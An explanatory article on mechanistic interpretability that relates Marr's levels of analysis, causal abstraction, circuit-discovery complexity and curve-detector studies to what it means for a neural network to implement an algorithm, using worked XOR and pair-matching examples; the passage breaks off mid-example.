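# From weights and circuits to algorithms: implementation-level analysis of artificial neural networks

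## What "implementation" means for a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them step by step until the network does well on example data. A large language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, has billions of them. Someone with a copy of the network can read each weight and repeat each multiplication, and may still not understand how the network gets its answers.

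Researchers often say that a trained network "implements" an algorithm, such as adding two numbers by carrying digits or closing a quotation by copying the mark that opened it. Most such statements come from mechanistic interpretability, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a trained network, unlike most compiled programs, never had source code. It is therefore not obvious what would make one reconstruction right and another wrong. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote that the field still has no precise notion of a valid interpretation.

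### Marr's three levels

Much of the vocabulary comes from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who argued in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn inputs into outputs. The implementation level covers the physical device that carries out those steps.

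Marr's example was a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds, because only addition meets all the conditions a bill should satisfy. A customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, returning an item should cancel its price, and neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in separate piles should change the total. At the algorithmic level, the register needs a way of writing numbers and a procedure that suits it, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. At the implementation level, gears or transistors may carry out the procedure, and a child with a pencil can follow the same one.

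Marr thought it was hard to infer an algorithm from the hardware because the levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and many devices can run the same algorithm. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, and he urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from neural recordings, especially before knowing what information the system has to represent. He put more trust in evidence from errors, because different algorithms fail in different ways when pushed to their limits. Such evidence persuaded him that the brain does not use the first algorithm he and Tomaso Poggio proposed for matching the images from the two eyes.

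The same division works for statements about language models, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) show with an example from grammar. The claim that a model can complete sentences grammatically is at the computational level. The claim that it finds the subject, works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and picks the matching verb form is at the algorithmic level. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number is at the implementation level.

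Marr used "implementation" to mean the physical machine, and some authors still do. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, treats Python code on a MacBook and a person sorting index cards by hand as two implementations of one algorithm. Interpretability researchers mostly leave the machine out. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, place the implementation level in the network's weights and units, and Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, refer to a "virtual substrate". Leaving the machine out makes sense because the same weights compute the same function, apart from rounding, on any chip that runs them, so the chip cannot explain why one network adds correctly and another does not. In this usage, the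 implementation level is the description of a network by its units, weights, activations and connections, where a unit is whatever part an analysis treats as basic.

### One input through a small network

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024 draft) contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1, a function called XOR. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind cannot compute XOR, because such a unit can only use one straight line to separate the inputs that produce 1 from those that produce 0.

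The basic part is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer. The XOR network has a middle layer of two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and one output neuron, y:

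h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

Take the input (1, 1). The first neuron gets 2 and the second gets 1. The output neuron computes 2 − 2 = 0, which is correct. The other inputs go the same way:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ indicates whether both are on, and the output neuron subtracts two from the count when they are. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activations in the middle layer, so nothing computed after that layer can depend on which input was on.

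Language models use a larger design, the transformer. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its result. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers read from it and write to it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate with attention layers. An MLP layer is a block of neurons much like the XOR network, and it works on each token separately. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the token it is writing to, and a key and a value for each token it may read from. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies.

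*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that uses these parts. The group, at OpenAI, trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. When a string opens with a double quote, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to that token. The first is positive for either kind of quote, and the second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. (These neurons use GELU, a smoother relative of ReLU.) Their outputs go into the residual stream. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and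 copies its type to the last token, and the model predicts a double quote.

The whole mechanism needs 12 nodes and 9 connections. Sparse models of this kind take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), extends the analysis from neurons to weights, with separate descriptions for the individual weights that feed the quote-detector neurons.

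### Whether the levels come apart

In the XOR network, implementation and algorithm are hard to separate because the neuron h₂ is both a part of the network and the variable "both inputs are on". Ku and colleagues argue more generally that neural networks blur the line between the two levels, so a good explanation of an AI system may have components at both. Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that until somebody interprets a trained network, the only "algorithm" anyone can point to is the forward pass, the full run of arithmetic from input to output. That answer is uninformative because it is true of every network.

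*The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) treats the levels as perspectives on a single mechanism. On this view, the same neuron can appear in descriptions at two levels without causing a problem. The algorithmic description is still useful because some patterns of organisation give the same result whatever the parts are. In the paper's example from cell biology, a biologist can know that two components that inhibit each other can act as a switch over a broad range of conditions, without knowing which molecules are involved. The switch needs a strong signal to turn on and stays on until the signal has fallen well below that strength.

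Bechtel and Shagrir add that findings at each level narrow the search at the others. Vilas and colleagues apply this to AI. If a transformer cannot compute a function, any account on which it does so is wrong, and researchers can use a hypothesis about the algorithm's steps to decide what to look for among the neurons. Vilas and colleagues also think the implementation level is easy to recognise in practice, because its descriptions use terms from model design, such as MLP layers, attention heads and activation functions.

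Two vocabularies do seem able to describe one network without conflict, but this does not mean that every network has an algorithmic description much shorter than its weights. Gao and colleagues allow that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Researchers have to check each network for a simple description, which requires a criterion for when an algorithm fits a network. Formal definitions of implementation are meant to provide that criterion.

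### Features, circuits and the ways to test them

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. In Gao and colleagues' model, one feature is whether a string opened with a single or a double quote. Features need not correspond one to one with neurons, so choosing which units to analyse is a separate problem. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour, such as the 12 nodes for closing strings.

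A probe is a small separate classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. In Davies and Khakzar's example, a probe receives a language model's activations for "The cat meows for dinner" and labels the words determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun.

Ablation replaces a part's activation with zero, an average or some other uninformative value to see what changes. Setting h₂ to zero in the XOR network changes the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and leaves the other three outputs correct. Setting it to 0.25, its average over the four inputs, makes three of the four outputs wrong. The choice of replacement value therefore determines whether a researcher would conclude that h₂ matters for one input or for three.

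Activation patching replaces a part's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, when the XOR network runs on (0, 1), changing h₂ to 1, its value on (1, 1), changes the output from 1 to 0.

### Three claims that need different evidence

"This part correlates with X" is the easiest claim to support. It requires a probe, or some simpler measure, that predicts X from the part's activations on inputs not used to fit it. It also requires some assurance that the probe's accuracy comes from information in the activations, because, as Davies and Khakzar note, a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers regardless of the network. Even a part that correlates perfectly with X may have no effect on the network's output. Suppose the XOR network had a third middle neuron that copies x₁ and has an outgoing weight of zero. A probe would read x₁ from it perfectly, but the zero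 weight would prevent the neuron from ever affecting an output.

Showing that part of a network matters for a behaviour requires an intervention. Gao and colleagues froze every node outside a circuit at its average, and the model still did the task. When they ablated only the circuit's nodes, it did badly. These results are good evidence that the model uses those nodes to do the task. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies stop at locating the relevant part and present its location as the explanation, without saying what the part does. They cite work on how a GPT model recalls facts, in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not mean that researchers could change the fact by editing those layers.

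The claim that "the network computes the answer by these steps" requires much more. Someone who makes it has to name the variables, find each of them in the network, show that the weights between them perform the stated operations, and rule out other algorithms that would pass the same tests. For example, one could describe the XOR network as computing "at least one input is on, and not both". A probe would support this description, since h₁ is above zero exactly when at least one input is on, and ablation would confirm that both neurons matter. Patching can distinguish this account from the counting account. If the network is run on (0, 1) with h₁ set to its activation from (1, 1), the first account predicts no change, because at least one input is on in both cases. The counting account predicts an output of 2, which is what the network gives.

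Errors on new inputs are evidence of the same kind, much as Marr thought. Gao and colleagues also studied how a model selects one or two brackets to close a Python list. In the circuit they found, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The average shrinks as the text grows, so the circuit predicts that the model will treat a long enough nested list as a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is evidence that the mistake isn't a quirk of sparse training, but finding the same steps in dense models would be stronger evidence, since they might fail on long lists for some other reason.

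Gao and colleagues express different levels of confidence in their explanations of three circuits. They are "confident" about the string-closing mechanism and "reasonably confident" about the bracket counter, but describe only what they "believe" to be the steps of the third circuit, which tracks a variable's type. They also concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require a stricter one that checks the proposed explanation itself against the network's behaviour.

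## When a network counts as carrying out an algorithm

### The rock that runs every program

By the simplest criterion, a physical system implements a program if its states can be mapped to the program's states so that the system moves between its own states in the order the program prescribes. Hilary Putnam, who had put forward a view of this kind in the 1960s, argued in 1988 that almost anything meets this criterion. John Searle similarly claimed that, by this criterion, the wall behind him runs the WordStar word processor.

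In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) goes through Putnam's proof that a rock implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose one alternates between two states, A and B, and consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. If s₁ stands for all the physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ for those of the second minute, and so on up to s₇, we can pair A with "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and B with "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other sequence of states.

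Chalmers replied that the mapping only describes one run. An automaton's rule also covers what would happen in other circumstances, and the rock fails this requirement in two ways. In slightly different weather, it might have left the sequence halfway through, so its transitions are unreliable. Most automata also have transitions that a given run never uses, and Putnam's mapping provides nothing for these. Chalmers did not rely on the complaint that "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" is an unnatural state, because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it.

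He then showed that his own repair was too weak. Suppose the rock contains a clock (a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it starts in). With the dial at position 1, the successive clock states can be paired with the states in the automaton's run. If some state P never comes up in that run, it can be paired with the first clock state at dial position 2, and the pairing continues from there. Every transition is then reliable, including those the original run doesn't use. Most physical objects contain parts that can serve as a clock and a dial.

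This is possible because each state of a finite-state automaton is a single label with no inner structure. Chalmers's solution was the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components. Its rule determines the next value of each component from the current values of the components and any input. To implement one, a system needs a separate part for each component, and these parts must influence one another as the rule specifies. Chalmers writes in the abstract of *On implementing a computation* (1994) that the system's causal structure "mirrors the formal structure of the computation". An automaton with 100 two-valued components has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the parts must respond correctly in each. A clock and a dial are of little use here because neither affects the other.

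Combinatorial state automata can naturally describe a neural network by treating its neurons as components, but they are a loose fit for algorithms. The transition rule can be any function of the whole current state, so an automaton may go from input to output in a single step, and nothing in the formalism identifies which intermediate steps are interesting.

### Whether computational explanation is causal

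Chalmers's answer assumes that explaining something by a computation means describing causes. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes the same assumption and notes that other philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, explicitly deny it. Marr's cash register suggests a possible reason to deny it. The register adds partly because only addition meets the conditions on a fair bill, but that fact isn't a cause inside the machine.

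A statement about the steps a network goes through concerns what depends on what inside the network, so a causal reading seems right for it, even if other computational explanations work differently. *How Computation Explains* (Richmond, 2022) offers a way to avoid part of the dispute. On its account, computational explanations help scientists build clear models of the causal structures they are looking for, and this does not require a theory of what computation ultimately is.

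### Running, intervening and translating

Geiger and colleagues define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. To run the model, one starts with the variables that depend on no others and computes the rest in order. A neural network already has this form, with neurons as variables. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), any program or algorithm can also be written in this form.

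An intervention changes a mechanism. A hard intervention, the basic kind, replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable keeps one value whatever happens upstream. Ablation and activation patching are both hard interventions and differ only in where the constant comes from.

Geiger and colleagues use the same example throughout, a small circuit, M, for a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For example, the answer is "yes" for two identical shapes next to two smiling faces, and also for two different shapes next to a smile and a frown. M has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. The variable B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, B₂ is 1 if A₃ = A₄, and the output C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂.

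Now let L be a detailed system, such as a network, and H a simpler model, such as M. Comparing them takes two translations. One, τ, turns a full set of values for L's variables into values for H's variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. The models match if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The left side of the equation is the result of intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. The two sides must give the same values. This requires much more than Putnam's mapping did, because the equation also covers what the network would do if someone forced its parts into other states.

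In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of network variables, and a rule computes the variable's value from that group alone. The groups don't overlap, and some network variables may belong to no group. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if these rules, which together make up the translation, satisfy the equation above.

### A network that compares two pairs

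Geiger and colleagues give a network with four inputs, two middle layers of four neurons and one output, and choose its weights by hand so that M is a constructive abstraction of it. Each row below holds the weights going out of one neuron, and each column the weights coming into one:

```
       W₁                    W₂               W₃
  1   −1    0    0      1   −1    1    0       1
 −1    1    0    0      1   −1    1    0       1
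  0    0    1   −1     −1    1    0    1     −0.99
  0    0   −1    1     −1    1    0    1     −0.99
```

With h for the first middle layer and g for the second, this amounts to:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)

y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

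In the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair is the same and the second is different. The first layer outputs (0, 0, 1, 0) because only x₃ − x₄ is positive. The second layer outputs (0, 1, 0, 1). The final output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which counts as "no", the correct answer.

For (1, 0, 0, 1), both pairs are different. The first layer's values are (1, 0, 0, 1) and the second layer's are (0, 0, 1, 1). The output sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0, the correct output (yes).

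To match the network with M, Geiger and colleagues assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. They read B₁ as 1 if h₁ = h₂. The second layer corresponds to nothing in M.

An interchange intervention tests this match by making the same patch in the network and in the algorithm. Both run on a base input, and a source input supplies the value to patch in. Suppose the base is (1, 1, 1, 0), the source is (1, 0, 0, 1), and we patch B₁. In M, the base gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, and the source gives B₁ = 0. After the patch both variables are 0, so M's answer changes from no to yes. In the network, h₁ and h₂ take their source values, 1 and 0, while h₃ and h₄ keep their base values, also 1 and 0. The second layer becomes (0, 0, 1, 1) and the output is 0, so the network's answer also changes from no to yes.

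A single agreement might be luck, but this network is small enough to cover all cases. On inputs of 0 and 1, h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair is the same and 1 if it is different, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. The output depends only on these two sums, so four rows cover every possible interchange intervention on B₁, B₂ or both:

| B₁ | B₂ | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ + h₄ | Sum before the last ReLU | Network's answer | C in M |
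|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | yes | 1 |

The last two weights in W₃ need their minus signs. At least one copy of the paper gives them as 0.99, which would make the sum in the bottom row 1.98, so the network would wrongly answer no whenever both pairs are different. A larger version of the example, in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), *Causal Abstraction*, subtracts the corresponding terms and uses three shapes instead of two values. It allows 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The accompanying code confirms that its handmade network and the algorithm agree in every case.

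For inputs of 0 and 1, weights of zero would work as well as −0.99, but the negative weights matter for other numbers. With (5, 3, 2, 1), the pairs differ by 2 and by 1, and a network with zeros would answer no because the two differences are unequal. With −0.99, the sum is 1 − 2.97, which is negative, so the answer is yes. But if one difference is more than 199 times the other, the sum becomes positive again and the network gives the wrong answer. Nothing in M would lead anyone to expect this error, although it follows directly from the weights.

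Geiger and colleagues also limit the interventions that count in constructive abstraction to values that the network can reach from real inputs. Suppose, for example, that someone sets h₁ and h₂ both to 5. The rule for B₁ gives "same" because they are equal, but the next layer adds them and gets 10, as if the first pair were very different. No input produces these activations, since at least one of h₁ and h₂ is always 0. Interchange interventions stay within the limit for each group they patch, because they copy values from actual runs. M therefore describes what the network does in its normal range, and may not be useful outside it.

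### Translating before grouping

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. In a network that had learned the two-pairs task from examples, Geiger and colleagues could not find separate groups for B₁ and B₂, because the same neurons carried information about both. They found the variables after rotating the activations, which means describing the same activations along different axes.

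Rotation is one example of a translation, a change from one set of variables to another that is invertible, meaning that one can always recover the original values. A more familiar example is describing the number 47 by its digits, 4 and 7. Setting the tens digit to 9 turns 47 into 97 and 32 into 92. This is an ordinary hard intervention on one digit, but not on the whole number, because the result still depends on what the number was.

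*Causal Abstraction* requires such operations to share two properties with hard interventions. Operations on different variables must give the same result in either order, and when two operations act on the same variable, the later one must override the earlier. Changing digits meets both conditions, but flipping a bit fails the second, because flipping it twice restores the original value instead of giving the same result as one flip.

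An algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of a network if it is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. The translation describes the network's state in new variables, and the constructive abstraction groups those variables. Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction-under-translation of the system. They leave open whether implementation requires something more.

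### A second circuit with the same answers

Their own counterexample shows why one might require more. The circuit M* takes the same four inputs as M. Its variable D₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂, like B₁ in M. But D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs, and the output C copies D₂. D₁ has no effect on any other variable, like a neuron whose outgoing weight is zero.

M* can still be translated into M. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. This gives the right value for B₂ because the second pair has the same relation as the first if the answer is yes, and the opposite relation if it is no. The translation is invertible because D₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ = B₂.

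The oddity appears when someone intervenes. Setting B₁ to 1 in M replaces one mechanism with a constant. The corresponding operation on M* fixes D₁ at 1 and also replaces the mechanism of D₂ with a new one that checks only whether A₃ and A₄ are equal. M* had no part that compared the second pair by itself until the experimenter added this one.

Ordinary patching distinguishes the two circuits, because changing B₁ in M always reverses the answer and changing D₁ in M* never does. So if "the network computes the answer by these steps" means that the steps produce the answer in the unmodified network, M* does not follow M's algorithm.

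Geiger and colleagues are more permissive. They are inclined to count M* as an implementation of M because the translation gives full control in principle. Any question of the form "what if B₁ had been different?" can be answered by performing some operation on M*. They think the case seems wrong because a true claim of implementation may still be a poor explanation, especially if it doesn't help to predict behaviour on new inputs. However, Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that with no limit on translations, and under mild assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network that solves the same task. The problem Putnam raised with his rock therefore returns, even when the match has to cover causes and counterfactuals.

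Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, start from a network description whose variables are already grouped into blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. They show which translations of that description preserve every constructive abstraction built on the blocks. Such a translation may change the description inside each block in any invertible way, and may move variables to new positions as long as their block labels move with them. Any other translation destroys at least one of the abstractions. For example, suppose a translation replaces x₁ with "x₁ XOR x₂" and leaves x₂ unchanged. The hard intervention "set x₁ to 0" then becomes "copy the current value of the second variable into the first", which is no longer a hard intervention.

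The translation from M* to M mixes D₁ and D₂ in this way. The theorem doesn't determine which blocks are the right ones, and a translation that mixes blocks may still preserve one particular abstraction. But the theorem does show that the danger comes from mixing variables that are separate in the original description. This is a problem in a trained network, because finding the variables may require mixing some neurons.

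*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, a stricter standard where the explanation's intermediate values must also closely match the model's activations layer by layer. M and M* agree on all sixteen inputs, so behavioural faithfulness does not distinguish them. Explanatory faithfulness seems closer to what researchers mean by a network's steps, but it still depends on what counts as a close match, which depends on the translations one allows.

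### What it takes to represent something

People who say that a network runs M usually also say that some part of it represents the property "these two faces have the same expression". Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for representation, which Jacqueline Harding set out in 2023: the part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property.

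In M, the variable B₂ meets all three conditions. If A₃ and A₄ stand for two faces, B₂ is 1 exactly when their expressions match, and the output depends on it. If both faces are smiling, setting B₂ to 0 makes the circuit act as if the expressions were different and give the wrong answer. In the handmade network, h₃ and h₄ together play this role. The first two conditions roughly correspond to what probing and intervening can show.

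It is hard to say which part of M* represents that the second pair is the same. No neuron or set of activation values corresponds to B₂ on its own, because its value lies in the relation between D₁ and D₂. Geiger and colleagues conclude that what represents it would have to be an operation on the circuit. One can accept that, but "represents" then means much less than it does when a researcher points to two neurons.

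### Judging an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes interpretability research on large models as a search for approximate abstractions. Researchers usually measure the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the source input is always the same as the base input, IIA is the share of ordinary inputs on which they agree.

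The network with the wrong signs, +0.99 instead of −0.99, answers yes only if both pairs are the same. Over all inputs of 0 and 1, weighted equally, it agrees with M on three of the four rows of the table, so its IIA for B₁ is 75%. If we leave out the inputs on which both pairs are different, its ordinary accuracy on the remaining twelve is 100%, but its IIA for B₁ is about 89%. This is because one time in nine the patch combines a "different" first pair from the source with a "different" second pair from the base, and the network gets that combination wrong. Interventions can therefore expose an error that no ordinary test on the same inputs would reveal, but the score depends on which inputs are used. *Causal Abstraction* lists two further choices behind any such score, how to measure the similarity between outcomes and which statistic to use to summarize the results.

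Even a score that everyone accepts doesn't settle the harder question of which algorithm a network is running. One can describe this network as running M badly, or as perfectly running a different algorithm, which outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ are both 1. The second description is plainly better, because that algorithm is as simple as M and always matches the network. Geiger and colleagues consider a less clear case, a network that matches M except that one pair of different inputs puts it into the state it normally enters for identical ones. It is natural to say that the network wrongly treats the two inputs as identical. But an algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network makes no error.

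We can call the network's answer a mistake, then, only if we prefer the less accurate algorithm, M. Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons to do so. First, M is simpler, and simpler algorithms may generally predict a system's future behavior better. Second, the network may be part of a larger system that registers its odd answer as an error and acts to correct it. Neither reason is a fact about the network's current weights and activations, so the third condition for representation, that misrepresentation be possible, seems to require something outside the definition of abstraction.

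### How hard it is to find a circuit

So far the algorithm and the match have been given. In practice, researchers often start with a behaviour and look for a small circuit that produces it. The handmade network has eight middle neurons, which gives 256 possible sets to try. With 100 neurons there are about 10³⁰. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any method can avoid this growth. They studied MLPs with single neurons as units and proved, for a range of questions, how the work required grows with network size.

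Their standard is polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. An NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time method that always succeeds unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The question also has a local version, where the circuit must behave as required on inputs given in advance, and a global version, where it must do so on every possible input.

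| Question | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output by itself? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set of neurons that, when patched, brings about a given output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
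| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | polynomial time | open |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without? | polynomial time | open |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but their solutions are quick to check. Checking a circuit on one input takes one run of the circuit and one of the full network. Researchers believe that the class Σ₂ᵖ is harder still. Its problems have the form "is there a circuit such that, for all inputs, ...?", and even checking a proposed circuit may be infeasible.

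Finding a small sufficient circuit is hard even in shallow networks. The optimisation versions of the sufficiency, ablation and patching questions that are hard to solve exactly are also hard to approximate in all five of the ways Adolfi and colleagues considered, including by methods that succeed only with high probability. Counting sufficient circuits is hard too, so it is difficult to tell whether a circuit found by a search is the only one or one of thousands.

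The circuit in the last row of the table, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal, can be found quickly. The method removes neurons one at a time, in any order, until the behaviour breaks. This must happen at some point because the full network gives the right output and, except in trivial cases, the empty one does not. The circuit just before the final removal is sufficient for the behaviour, and the last neuron removed is one it needs. The rest of the circuit may still contain many neurons that do nothing for the behaviour.

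Adolfi and colleagues think existing tools find roughly this kind of quasi-minimal circuit. They point to a popular automated method, published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, that removes components one by one as long as the behaviour barely changes. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain why its circuits often look convincing but contain superfluous parts, or fail on inputs outside the dataset used to find them.

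These worst-case results show that no fast method works on every network, but trained networks may still have some regular structure that makes their circuits easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues allow for this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also suggest translating the local questions into a form that can be given to SAT solvers, programs that often work well on NP-complete problems. They add that it is feasible to test whether a behaviour survives the loss of any few neurons from a given set, provided the set is small.

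The results also do not make it hard to test a particular circuit that someone has already found. They do suggest caution about calling a circuit "the circuit for this behaviour", since a search that finishes quickly has probably not ruled out smaller circuits. The results apply to circuits made of single neurons. A search over attention heads or whole layers has far fewer combinations to check, but it leaves open what happens inside each head or layer.

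## Choosing the parts: neurons, directions and weight components

A circuit is a set of units, so researchers have to choose the units before looking for circuits, and a bad choice can hide a mechanism. For example, in the network that Geiger and colleagues trained on the two-pairs task, a search over sets of neurons would have missed B₁, which appeared only after a rotation.

### Neurons that detect curves

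Single neurons are the obvious units, and sometimes they work well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2016 researchers had found neurons in language networks that track quotation marks, brackets and line length. The most thorough study of this kind, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), examined ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a different orientation.

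For one of these neurons, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, according to whether they contained a suitable curve. The labels matched the activations well when the neuron fired strongly. But the neuron is active in about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly. When the group weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. A closer look at the rest revealed some labelling errors, where Cammarata had missed faint curves.

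The group also drew artificial curves, which raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average. As they rotated a curve, one neuron's response faded and the next one's grew. The neurons are also fragile, because barely visible changes in a curve's orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

All this is evidence about what the neurons detect. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looked at the weights to find out how the neurons detect it. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position in the image patch, connects an early, cruder curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The large positive weights lie along a curve of the shape that the later neuron detects, so it adds up evidence of short curve segments at the positions they would occupy in a longer curve. Olah and colleagues acknowledge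 that they do not understand the role of many smaller weights.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, checked this reading by building a curve detector themselves. They used their understanding of the algorithm to set about 50,000 parameters, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers, rather than copying the trained values. Edge detectors feed line detectors, and line and early curve detectors feed the final curve neurons. The task was manageable partly because the ten curve detectors are rotated copies of one design.

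The handmade neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to changes in colour and texture. The algorithm that the group read from the weights is therefore enough to detect curves, but the weaker results on colour and texture suggest that some of the small, unexplained weights in InceptionV1 also matter.

### Different weights, same function

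Even when neurons are good units, the size of a weight can mislead. In the XOR network, the neuron h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) has an outgoing weight of −2. Suppose we multiply its incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

h₂ = ReLU(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10)

y = ReLU(h₁ − 0.2h₂)

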